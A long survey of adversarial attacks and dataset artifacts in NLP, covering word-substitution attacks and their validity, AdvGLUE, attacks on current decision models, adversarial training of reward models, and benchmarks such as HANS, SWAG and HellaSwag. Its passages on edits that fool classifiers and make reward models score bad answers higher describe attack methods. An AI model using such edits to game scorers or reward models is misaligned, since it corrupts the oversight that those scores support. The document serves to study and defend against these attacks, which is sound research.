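In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues observe that readers can always tell two different texts apart, so text has no exact equivalent of the limit on pixel changes in images. They sort the limits used in its place into four types, building on Gilmer and colleagues' rules for attackers, and illustrate each type with a line from Shakespeare.

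| What should be preserved | How a program can check it | A change that breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Similarity of word or sentence embeddings | "a winter's day" for "a summer's day" |
| Grammar | Errors found by a grammar checker | "Shall I compares thee" |
| Most of the characters | Number of character edits | "5umm3r's" for "summer's", among other misspellings |
| An unaltered appearance | A classifier trained to detect altered text | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

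None of these rules guarantees validity. Preserving the meaning usually keeps the recorded answer right, but if the task is to tell modern from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning and changes the answer. Conversely, a long film review can lose some of its meaning and still be plainly negative. Human studies of these attacks have reached very different conclusions, partly because researchers asked participants about the meaning in some studies and about the answer in others.

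### Human judgments of the edits

Jin and colleagues had judges assess 100 altered sentences from MR. The judges gave the original and altered versions the same label 92 percent of the time, and rated their similarity at 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues objected that people may call two texts similar just because few words differ. They instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and required an average of at least 4. TextFooler scored 3.28 and the genetic algorithm 2.70. In one case, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". According to a grammar checker, 50 percent of TextFooler's texts and 32 percent of the genetic algorithm's had more errors than the originals.

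Morris and colleagues then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds to levels that matched human judgment and added a grammar check. The average rating for meaning rose to about 4, but the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95 percent to 5–15 percent across five datasets. When they removed only the stricter limit on word similarity, the success rate rose to between 53 and 87 percent. Most of TextFooler's success had therefore depended on replacing words with others that were not close synonyms. Under the same constraints, the genetic algorithm succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler, so TextFooler's better published results had come from looser constraints.

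Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, were harsher. They showed online workers single word changes in context, from four attacks on BERT. Only 24 percent of TextFooler's changes scored above 5 on a seven-point scale, where 5 meant that the worker somewhat agreed that the meaning was preserved. An attack usually changes several words, so they estimated the share of valid attacks as

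$$\sum_i p(i)\,q^{\,i},$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of attacks that change $i$ words and $q$ is the share of acceptable changes. With $q$ = 0.24, an attack that changes two words is valid about 6 percent of the time, and one that changes three words about 1 percent. They concluded that between 96 and 99 percent of successful attacks do not preserve the meaning. They also pointed out that the thresholds chosen by Morris and colleagues exclude many changes that people accept, so the success rates of 5 to 15 percent may understate how often a valid attack exists.

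The results are quite different if the only test is whether the original label is still correct. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, attacked a RoBERTa model on 170 whole film reviews. TextFooler fooled the model on 99.4 percent of them, and independent readers judged that 93 percent of those altered reviews kept their original sentiment. It therefore found a valid failure for about 92 percent of the reviews. People told to fool the model by replacing words while preserving the meaning succeeded on 48.8 percent, and only 58 percent of their successes kept the sentiment. But they needed far fewer queries, 10.9 on average.

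Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, found much lower rates in a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks by twelve methods. In a sample of 5,581, workers confirmed the original label for about half of the altered texts in the sentiment datasets (52.4 percent in IMDB) and for 81 percent of abusive comments. Labels may hold more often for abuse because a comment usually stays abusive when a few words change. The choice of attack probably doesn't fully explain the difference from Mozes and colleagues' result on IMDB, because the twelve methods' overall rates ranged only from 61.1 to 73.9 percent.

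Some invalid changes come from the sources of the synonyms. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang (2022) examined four common ways of proposing replacements and found that a large share of the suggestions were ungrammatical or changed the meaning. Methods that use the dictionary WordNet, for example, ignore which sense a word has in the sentence. Researchers are still developing such attacks. The genetic algorithm in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) takes its replacements from word embeddings, as its 2018 predecessor did.

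### AdvGLUE: filtering the altered items

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, turned these attacks into a fixed dataset, usually shortened to AdvGLUE. They started from five tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language tests: one on sentiment, one on whether two questions are duplicates, and three on inference. They used 14 methods in all, covering misspellings, synonyms, paraphrases, distracting additions and items written by people. Most of the automatic attacks went through the following filters:

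1. They made the altered items using one BERT model, one RoBERTa model and a group of RoBERTa models, and kept only those that fooled all three.
2. They removed items in which more than 15 percent of the words had changed. For attacks that rewrote whole sentences, they kept the versions that a similarity score ranked closest to the original.
3. Five trained workers labelled each remaining item. At least four had to agree, and their label had to match the original.

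About 90 percent of the items failed, many of them before anyone looked at them. The first two filters removed 60 to 80 percent of the items, often because an item that fooled one model did not fool the others. This breakdown doesn't support the statement in Wang and colleagues' abstract that the failed items changed the meaning or misled people. Of the items that people judged, 30 to 40 percent failed for lack of agreement and another 20 to 30 percent because the agreed label had changed. In total, 50 to 70 percent of the items people checked failed, which is still far too many to use such items unchecked.

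Misspellings survived the filtering most often. The workers also agreed about them much more often before any filtering, presumably because readers can work out the original word from a misspelling but not from a replacement.

The finished test set has 4,978 items. Models trained on the ordinary GLUE data scored as follows:

| Model | Average on GLUE | Average on AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (large) | 85.76 | 33.68 |
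| ELECTRA (large) | 93.16 | 41.69 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 91.44 | 50.21 |
| DeBERTa (large) | 92.67 | 60.86 |

BERT and RoBERTa were at a disadvantage because the first filter kept only items that had fooled models of the same two types. The filter did not use ELECTRA, which still lost more than 50 points, so the failures were not confined to the models used to make the items. Wang and colleagues put human accuracy on the filtered items at 85 to 92 percent, depending on the task, by comparing one worker's answer with the majority answer of a group of five that included that worker. Since at least four of the five had to agree, the result could hardly have been much below 80 percent.

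### When a synonym slightly changes the sentiment

Ebrahimi and colleagues give an example from a very negative review: "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable." When they replace "good" with "terrific", the classifier gets it wrong. "Terrific" is stronger than "good", so the meaning has changed a little. But the praise is sarcastic and applies only to the film's name, so if anything the review is now harsher, and the original label still fits. By contrast, one attack in TCAB changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". The original label no longer fits that text, so the model was right to change its answer.

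Ebrahimi and colleagues also give a harder case, in which "satisfying" replaces "pleasing" in "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort". The sentence mixes praise with complaint, but the dataset allows only the labels "positive" and "negative". Suppose the recorded label is "negative", and readers rate the original 2.8 on a five-point scale and the new version 3.1. If a model's confidence in "positive" moves from 0.48 to 0.53, its shift closely matches the readers', and the recorded label is out of date. A move from 0.05 to 0.95 would be too large whichever label was recorded. A test that counts only changes in the predicted label treats both as the same failure. It would be fairer to have readers rate both versions and compare the size of their shift with the model's.

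There is some evidence that models often fail where people are also less sure. *Double Perturbation* (2021) compared original sentences with altered ones on which a synonym swap changed the model's answer. People kept the same judgment of sentiment after the swap for 85 percent of the original sentences but only 71 percent of the altered ones. Inference labels don't lie on a scale as sentiment does, so a small change in wording can change the correct answer. Jin and colleagues note that if the premise is about a kid running, changing "a kid is running" to "a girl is running" turns a conclusion that must be true into one that may or may not be.

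### Current models

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, tested the same kinds of edits on current decision models, which choose an option, judge a statement or give a score instead of writing free text. Companies use such models to filter content, route requests and select software tools. The researchers altered 1,332 items with misspellings, word replacements and rewritten sentences, and used a model called Jev to find the damaging versions. Citing AdvGLUE on the danger of invalid edits, they then had two other language models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answer the altered items. An edit passed only if both still gave the recorded answer. The table shows how often at least one edit made a model fail on an item it had originally got right.

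| Model | Any edit | Edits that passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 69.7% | 36.6% |
| Bosun | 38.9% | 22.5% |
| KEV | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9% | 19.5% |
| OpenJEV | 45.4% | 12.8% |
| AutoTrust | 48.8% | 12.5% |

Checking the answers also changed the models' ranking. Bosun seemed the most robust of the six before the check, but only Jev did worse after it. The check is imperfect because the two language models that do it can reject an edit that people would find harmless, or both make the same mistake.

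The models' vulnerability depended heavily on the task. When they had to choose the right software function for a request, valid edits rarely caused failures (3.3 percent for Jev and at most 1.7 percent for the others). On multiple-choice knowledge questions, valid edits caused failures on 64.1 percent of items for Jev and 23.5 to 62.5 percent for the others. In every group of tasks, ordinary paraphrases, used as a baseline, caused fewer valid failures in Jev than the attacks did.

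When the models judged each possible answer to the knowledge questions separately, the rate of valid failures was lower for all six (39.6 percent for Jev) than in the multiple-choice format, but the rate before the check was slightly higher. The two checking models may have found the separate judgments harder, so this is weak evidence that the format itself makes a model more robust.

Lan and colleagues also selected 141 edits that tended to fool several models, had people review each one, and tested them on 30 models. All 30 made mistakes, including the 24 not used in the selection. The most resistant model failed on 11.4 percent of the edits to items it had originally got right. Because the edits were chosen for their tendency to fool models, these rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary typing error causes a wrong answer.

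### Training on edited text

Early results from adversarial training on text were mixed. Ebrahimi and colleagues generated new character edits throughout training, which lowered their attack's success rate from 98.2 to 69.3 percent and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary news items. Training with random character edits lowered the success rate only to 95.6 percent. When Jin and colleagues added a fixed set of TextFooler's examples to the training data, BERT's accuracy under attack on MR rose from 11.5 to 18.7 percent. Morris and colleagues found no significant gain in robustness in a similar experiment.

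Even random edits can help in training when they resemble those in the text a model will process. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that training on artificial misspellings helped translation systems handle real ones, collected from Wikipedia's edit history and corrected essays. Hauser and colleagues replaced important words with random near neighbours during training, which cut TextFooler's success rate on Yelp reviews from 90.5 to 29.8 percent. When the model also classified eight randomly reworded copies of each review and the results were combined, the rate fell to 4.4 percent, while standard accuracy dropped by less than a point. An adaptive attack, designed against this defence, might succeed more often.

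*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) largely avoids the validity problem by studying models that score texts, such as search systems and the reward models used to train chatbots. The attacker makes up to 512 edits to a bad answer, trying to make a reward model score it above a good one. Misspelling or reordering the words of a bad answer is unlikely to make it good, so nobody has to check that the edits preserve its meaning. The table shows how often the attack succeeded and, in brackets, the average number of edits, counting failures as 512.

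| Extra training for the reward model | Simple letter and word edits | Word swaps chosen by gradient | Word swaps proposed by a language model | Accuracy on ordinary comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 63.3% |
| Simple letter and word edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 63.0% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 62.7% |
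| Several methods combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 62.9% |

After the combined training, every attack needed more edits and accuracy was almost unchanged. In search systems, ordinary performance even improved slightly. Training on paraphrases helped very little. The better reward models were also useful in practice. Another language model rated answers from chatbots trained with them above answers from chatbots trained with the ordinary reward model, by 46.1 to 39.9 percent in one comparison, with the rest tied.

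Training one search model on letter and word edits did not protect it against added text. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage raised the model's score for the passage 21.1 percent of the time before this training and 23.0 percent after it. With training on inserted text, the rate was 0.2 percent.

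## Giveaway patterns in language datasets

Misspellings, synonyms and distracting sentences test how models handle altered items. Other language researchers worried that unaltered items might contain clues that let a program find the right answer without understanding the text, so they built tests in which such clues don't help. Models often do badly on these tests, but the researchers mostly chose the items by reasoning about a suspected shortcut rather than by collecting a model's errors.

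### Questions in pairs

In 2012 Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed *The Winograd Schema Challenge* as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. They objected that programs could use jokes and evasions to get through a conversation. In their test, a machine must identify what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase.

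The pairing defeats many shortcuts. A program that always picks the first thing mentioned, or the noun that is more common in English, gives the same answer to both versions of a pair, so it gets exactly one right. Because the test uses one version of each pair, chosen at random, such a program scores about 50 percent, the same as guessing.

Pairing doesn't help if the clue lies in the changed word. Levesque and colleagues warn against pairing "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" with a version ending in "carcinogenic". Only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a program can ignore the rest of the sentence. They also replaced a racecar with a delivery truck in a question about which vehicle was going fast, because racecars are strongly associated with speed.

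The questions in the Winograd Schema Challenge were meant to be "Google-proof", meaning that access to a large body of text would not help much. In a 2016 competition, no program did much better than chance. By November 2019, a system built on pretraining answered 90.1 percent of a standard set of 273 questions correctly, so large bodies of text did help. The score alone can't show whether the system had learned the relevant facts about the world or subtler clues in the wording.

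### Answering without the premise

For SNLI and MultiNLI, workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. The label depends on both sentences, so a program given only the hypothesis should rarely do better than one that always picks the most common label. Two groups tested this in 2018. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues used a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of adjacent words (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*). Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues used a neural network (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*).

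| Dataset | Most common label | Simple classifier, hypothesis only | Neural network, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) reports that even RoBERTa reached only 72.0 percent on SNLI hypotheses. Simple word patterns therefore account for most of the information a hypothesis contains about its label.

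Poliak and colleagues counted how often each word $w$ occurs with each label $l$ and calculated

$$p(l\,|\,w) = \frac{\text{count}(w,l)}{\text{count}(w)} .$$

If a word carried no information about the label, this would be about a third for every label. Some SNLI words are far from that:

| Word in the hypothesis | Label | Share with that label | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | contradiction | 100% | 52 |
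| sleeping | contradiction | 88% | 108 |
| cat | contradiction | 84% | 49 |
| tall | neutral | 93% | 44 |
| because | neutral | 83% | 23 |
| instrument | entailment | 90% | 20 |

The premises are photo captions, and most describe an activity. A worker who needs a false sentence quickly can write that the person is asleep, or change a dog to a cat. The worker can make a neutral sentence by adding a detail or reason that the caption doesn't mention, and an entailed one by replacing "guitar" with "instrument". Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the workers' instructions encouraged these shortcuts, because the sample hypotheses included "animals outdoors" and "to catch a stick". Length is also a clue, since half of all hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks are neutral.

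A model can score well without the premise even when the dataset is not flawed. Poliak and colleagues' network, which saw only the hypotheses, did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. On one of them it scored 86.6 percent, while the best published system had reached 80.6. Many hypotheses in that dataset say that something was sentient, which is plainly true of experts and false of a campaign. The network was using general knowledge about words, which is a legitimate part of understanding language even if it makes the premise unnecessary. In another dataset the clue was clearly an accident of automatic word replacement, which had left many of the "not entailed" hypotheses ungrammatical.

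Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into items their simple classifier got right ("easy") and items it got wrong ("hard") to see how much ordinary models gained from the artifacts. The best of three inference models scored 93.4 percent on the easy SNLI items and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. On MultiNLI, it scored 87.6 and 64.1 percent. They compare this to Jia and Liang's finding that added sentences sharply lowered scores on SQuAD, so research on dataset artifacts and research on adversarial examples were connected by 2018.

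The hard set consists of one model's failures, but that model was not given the premise, so its errors indicate a missing or misleading clue, not a difficult inference. The split still exaggerates the problem somewhat, because mislabeled items are likely to end up in the hard set when the usual clues point to a different label. Filtering also creates new patterns. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses. They suggest balancing artifacts across labels instead of trying to eliminate them. Le Bras and colleagues remove predictable items automatically, without first identifying the clue.

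### Shortcuts that someone predicted

The way the two sentences match can also be a clue. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) proposed three rules that a model might learn instead of real inference, and built a test set called HANS on which each rule fails half the time. The table gives the results for a BERT model that had scored 84 percent on MultiNLI.

| Rule: the premise entails | Example where the rule fails | Accuracy where the rule works | Accuracy where it fails |
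|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| any complete grammatical unit in it (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

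McCoy and colleagues had reason to expect this. In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 examples support the lexical overlap rule and only 261 contradict it. Of the contradicting examples, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model can keep the rule and treat negation as an exception.

HANS contains 1,000 examples from each of 30 sentence templates, and no model was used to choose them. A set of BERT's own errors would also have produced a low score, but it would not have explained the errors. HANS tests the prediction that a model following the rules should score near 100 percent where they give the right answer and near zero where they fail. A model that could not understand the sentences might guess and score 50 percent in both cases. Three older models fitted the prediction even better than BERT, scoring at most 11 percent where the rules fail.

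The sentences are also hard for people. Online workers averaged 76 percent, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of the 200 workers for failing simple control questions, while three linguists averaged 97 percent. But the workers did about equally well whether the correct answer was entailment (75 percent) or non-entailment (77 percent), so they were not following the rules.

McCoy and colleagues attribute BERT's failures mainly to the training data. Other tests had shown that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, yet it still predicted that "The doctor saw the lawyer" entails "The lawyer saw the doctor". When they added 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates to its training data, its accuracy on HANS rose to about 100 percent, and its MultiNLI score did not drop.

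Some of that gain came from learning the templates. When the researchers left some templates out of training, BERT still did well on several of them but scored zero on others. Another group tested comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. The extra training raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28 to 73 percent for short sentences, but only from 26 to 33 percent for long ones. Jia and Liang's retrained model had similarly learned the position of their distractors.

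RoBERTa, a larger model than BERT, scored higher than BERT on the items where each of the three rules fails, but it did better than guessing only where lexical overlap fails. Le Bras and colleagues report that RoBERTa, trained on SNLI, scored 88.4 percent on those items, compared with 28.2 percent on the subsequence items and 21.7 percent on the constituent items.

### Small edits that change the answer

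HANS covers only shortcuts that its makers thought of. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend a more general check. Experts take an item from an existing test set and change it slightly, usually so that the right answer changes too. In a question about the order of events, for example, replacing "once she was picked" with "before she was picked" reverses the order. Formally, a contrast set for an item $x$ is a sample from

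$$\{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \epsilon\},$$

where $y'$ is the correct answer for $x'$ and $d$ measures the distance between two items. In practice nobody calculates $d$, and the experts judge what counts as a small change.

Gardner and colleagues cite Szegedy and colleagues only to distinguish their own contrast sets from adversarial examples, which they call "almost the methodological opposite." An attack tries to change the model's answer while keeping the right answer the same. A contrast set tests for overstability by changing the right answer and checking whether the model's answer changes with it. The experts who write contrast sets work without a model, because seeing its answers would bias their edits towards its weaknesses.

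They made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested people, in this case members of the research team who had not written the edits, on four of them:

| Dataset | Model, original | Model, edited | Model, all versions right | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (for or against a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
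| Quoref (tracking who or what is meant) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a text to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

Models' scores fell more than people's on every dataset, though the Quoref edits were clearly harder for people too. The scores for getting all versions right are less alarming than they look. If a model's errors on the original and edited film reviews were unrelated, it would get both right about 79 percent of the time (0.938 × 0.842), very close to the observed 77.8 percent. A good score proves little, because the experts can write only a few of the possible edits.

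Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had already used similar edits for training as well as testing. They call the association between a feature and a label spurious if changing the feature would not change the correct label. For example, a film's genre may predict whether a review is positive, but changing the genre need not change the verdict. They paid online workers to reverse the sentiment of 2,440 film reviews without making unnecessary changes. An older type of network trained on the originals scored 79.3 percent on original reviews and 55.7 percent on edited ones. When trained on both, it scored 81.7 percent on the originals and 92.0 percent on the edited reviews.

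They did the same for SNLI, where workers rewrote each premise to fit the other two labels and left the hypothesis unchanged. Each of these hypotheses then appeared with all three labels, so the hypothesis alone did not indicate the label, just as the unchanged words of a Winograd schema do not indicate the answer. A model trained on only the hypotheses from the combined data did hardly better than chance.

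However, such edits can remove a clue from a dataset without teaching a model what to use instead, and they may not be worth the effort as training data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that they helped models on other datasets no more than the same number of ordinary examples, and sometimes made models less robust to challenge sets.

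### Artifacts and non-robust features

Annotation artifacts, like the non-robust features of images, predict the recorded label on ordinary test data, so ordinary training rewards a model for using them. In both cases, the data is partly to blame for the model's failures. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019) concludes from the hard and easy test sets that failures on adversarial examples are not the models' fault, since models could reach high accuracy on the data more easily by means other than understanding. Ilyas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about images in the same year.

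This is an analogy, however, not a documented influence. Gururangan, Poliak, McCoy and their colleagues all published before Ilyas and colleagues. Le Bras and colleagues published later but based their argument on earlier studies of flawed datasets. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) does cite Tsipras and colleagues, but only to explain why accuracy may fall slightly when a model stops using shortcuts.

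Unlike a non-robust feature, which fails under attack, an artifact can fail without an attacker, just because new data come from another source. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that treats "Spielberg" as a sign of a positive review. The name may help with film reviews but is useless for restaurant reviews.

People can read the word "sleeping" but cannot see a non-robust pattern in a photograph. To discover that the word is a clue, though, they need to count over many hypotheses. Wang and colleagues automated part of the search. They listed the words a model relied on most, kept those that mattered in one dataset but not in another, and tested whether replacing them with synonyms lowered the model's accuracy. Online workers then judged whether the 50 leading candidates really were shortcuts. They agreed that all 50 were shortcuts in reviews of kitchen goods, but only 32 percent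 in film reviews. Le Bras and colleagues go further and try to remove artifacts that people would not recognise.

The largest difference from image datasets is that no distance limit defines an artifact in language data. Ilyas and colleagues can call a feature non-robust because they first fix the permitted changes to an image. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier test that added "and true is true" to hypotheses, which lowers their word overlap with the premise but leaves the label correct. Word overlap is non-robust if the permitted changes include that addition, but otherwise it may be robust.

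Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a statistical definition instead. They argue that in tasks requiring real understanding, no single word should be correlated with a label, so every such correlation is spurious. This makes artifacts easy to detect. In Poliak and colleagues' count, about 95 of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping" were in contradictions. If the word carried no information about the label, the expected number would be about 36, with a standard deviation of about 5.

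Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that almost every word will be correlated with some label, and that the correlation does not show whether relying on the word is dangerous. He uses a toy grammar to show that a word can be correlated with the label even if changing the word would not affect the label, and uncorrelated even if changing it would. Deciding which correlations matter therefore takes knowledge of the task.

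*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label, such as "Spielberg", from those that are necessary for predicting it but not sufficient, such as "not". The two kinds need different repairs. One can train a model to ignore "Spielberg", but a model that ignored "not" would misread many sentences. The model has to learn how negation combines with the rest of the sentence, and the training data may contain few examples of some combinations.

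### Artifacts and large language models

The same paper suggests that large language models may do better, because they have learned more constructions and can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. A model that never trains on SNLI's examples has little chance to learn that "sleeping" signals a contradiction there. However, this is only a reason to expect less reliance on artifacts, and measurements would be needed to confirm it.

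Artifacts are still a problem for models trained on a benchmark's own examples. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains an ELECTRA model on hypotheses alone to capture the clues they contain about the label. Product-of-experts training usually multiplies the main model's probabilities by those of such a biased model before calculating the loss. If the biased model gives the right label a probability of 0.9 and the main model gives three labels equal probability, the loss is about 0.1, compared with 1.1 for the main model alone. The main model therefore gains little from learning the same clues and more from items whose label can't be predicted from the hypothesis alone.

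ELECTRA is far smaller than current chatbots and learns its clues during fine-tuning, so such results are weak evidence about chatbots. A more direct check would be to give a large language model a benchmark's questions without the passages they depend on. A score above chance would suggest giveaway patterns, but it could also come from general knowledge, as with the sentient experts, or from test items in the model's training text.

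## Filtering out what a model finds easy

McCoy and colleagues had to guess which shortcuts a model might use before they could write HANS. Zellers and colleagues wanted to avoid such guesses when they made SWAG, their 2018 sentence-completion dataset. Citing the studies of annotation artifacts by Gururangan, Poliak and their colleagues, they trained simple models to recognise the right answers by style, and replaced the wrong answers that these models ruled out too easily. They also used the word "adversarial" in a new sense, to describe a whole dataset rather than an altered version of an original item.

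### A definition for whole datasets

On this definition, a dataset is adversarial for a model if the model does badly on it even after training on other items from the same dataset. Let $\mathcal{D}$ contain $N$ items $(x_i, y_i)$. For each item in turn, one trains the model $f$ on all the others,

$$\theta_i^{\star} = \operatorname*{argmin}_{\theta}\, L\big(f_\theta,\ \mathcal{D}\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big),$$

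and then averages the loss on the items left out:

$$I(\mathcal{D}, f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_{\theta_i^{\star}},\ \{(x_i,y_i)\}\big).$$

The dataset is adversarial with respect to $f$ if one expects $I$ to be high.

This is a stricter requirement than Jia and Liang's. Their model coped well with distractors like those it had been retrained on, so its earlier failures came partly from a difference between training and test data. Under the new definition, the training and test items come from the same source, and $f$ still learns nothing from the training items that helps it on the test items.

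The definition doesn't refer to people, so a dataset labelled by coin toss would be adversarial for every model and also worthless. Validity therefore needs a separate check. The result also holds only for the model $f$ that the makers chose.

### How SWAG was made

Nobody can maximise $I$ directly, because there are far too many possible choices of wrong answers. Zellers and colleagues used an approximate method that they called adversarial filtering:

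1. They took two consecutive captions of a video. The context is the first caption and the opening noun phrase of the second, and the right answer is the way the second caption really continues.
2. A language model wrote 1,023 other endings for each context. Nine of these served as the current wrong answers.
3. They split the contexts at random, 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing, and trained a classifier on the larger part to tell real endings from generated ones.
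4. For each context in the smaller part, they looked for easy wrong endings, which the classifier scored below the real one. They replaced two of these with endings from the pool that the classifier scored higher.
5. They made a new split, trained a new classifier and repeated the process until its accuracy stopped falling.

The classifier combined four small models that used features such as length, common words and how predictable the text was. The models were mostly given only the second caption, so they had little information about whether an ending fitted the situation. This was deliberate, since the aim was to remove stylistic clues while still requiring common sense to choose the right ending. Filtering lowered the classifier's accuracy from about 60 percent to close to chance.

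Online workers then saw each real ending among five generated ones. They ranked the real ending best only 53.5 percent of the time and second best another 20.2 percent. The researchers dropped the real ending as an answer in the remaining quarter of cases, and never used a generated ending as a wrong answer if a worker had ranked it best. The finished dataset has 113,000 questions and cost $23,000.

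A simple word-based classifier that had reached 67.0 percent on SNLI without the premises scored only 29.0 percent on SWAG, where guessing gives 25 percent. The best model scored 59.2 percent, and the majority vote of five people scored 88 percent. A network with better word representations scored 42.9 percent from the endings alone, which should have caused more concern because it meant some clues had survived the filter. Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that subtle artifacts probably remained and suggested that others repeat the filtering with stronger models.

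### What BERT had learned

BERT appeared within months and scored over 86 percent. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) removed parts of the questions in both training and testing to find out how it did so.

| What BERT was given | Accuracy on SWAG |
|---|---|
| Context and endings | 86.7% |
| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with their words in random order | 60.4% |

Even the last figure is higher than the best earlier model's score with the whole question. BERT needed only 64 training examples to outperform that model, which had trained on the full set, but more than 16,000 to approach human accuracy. Zellers and colleagues concluded that BERT had mainly learned to tell human writing from machine writing.

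The evidence for this is strong but has limits. BERT lost 12 points without the context, so it made some use of the situation. Rejecting an ending that would be absurd in any context is also a small part of common sense. But these points do much less to explain why BERT still picked the right ending so often when the words were shuffled.

To find out why the filter had left so many clues, they ran it again with BERT-Large as the classifier. On endings from SWAG's old language model, BERT's accuracy levelled off at about 75 percent. On endings from GPT, a stronger model that OpenAI had released in 2018, it fell below 30 percent. Filtering can only swap one generated ending for another, so it can't hide the real ending if nearly all 1,023 candidates are recognisable as machine writing.

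### HellaSwag

HellaSwag uses the same method, with GPT writing the wrong endings and BERT-Large as the filter. About a third of its contexts are video captions and the rest come from WikiHow, a website of practical instructions. One WikiHow question is about what drivers should do at a red light, and one of the wrong answers is to stop for no more than two seconds.

How far filtering lowered BERT's accuracy depended on the length of the endings. Accuracy fell to about 35 percent with one generated sentence per WikiHow ending, 40 percent with two, and 50 percent with three. Longer endings give the generator more chances to make a visible mistake, which helps people as well as models. Zellers and colleagues settled on two sentences, a length at which people noticed nonsense that BERT mostly missed.

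The video captions were much shorter, and at first people scored only 60 percent on them. Over several rounds, workers rated the endings and the researchers replaced those that seemed realistic. The researchers then kept the 70,000 contexts on which workers were most likely to pick the right answer. On the finished test set, BERT-Large scored 47.3 percent, GPT 41.7 percent and the best model from the SWAG paper 33.3 percent, while people scored 95.6 percent.

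That 48-point gap is partly due to selection. The makers chose wrong endings that were hard for BERT and contexts that were easy for people, so the gap would be smaller on questions chosen without these criteria. The gap still shows that many such questions exist, and that BERT could not learn to answer them from tens of thousands of similar ones. Training on SWAG didn't help either. A BERT-Large model trained on it scored 34.6 percent on HellaSwag.

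Zellers and colleagues extrapolated from the models of the time that reaching human accuracy on HellaSwag would take $10^9$ hours of pretraining on a single graphics processor, or more than 100,000 years, unless methods improved. They expected models to solve it eventually, and proposed that researchers then build a new version with the best generator and filter available. They would consider the task itself solved only when researchers could no longer build such a version.

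### HellaSwag today

HellaSwag is now close to its ceiling for strong models. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports 95.5 percent for Jev, one of the decision models whose robustness Lan and colleagues tested. The highest score on LLM Reference's *HellaSwag* leaderboard is 99.1 percent, from a test Cloudflare ran in October 2026. The dataset is still useful for distinguishing small models that have only been pretrained. *Think Twice* (2026) compares more than a dozen of these, most of which score between 75 and 81 percent.

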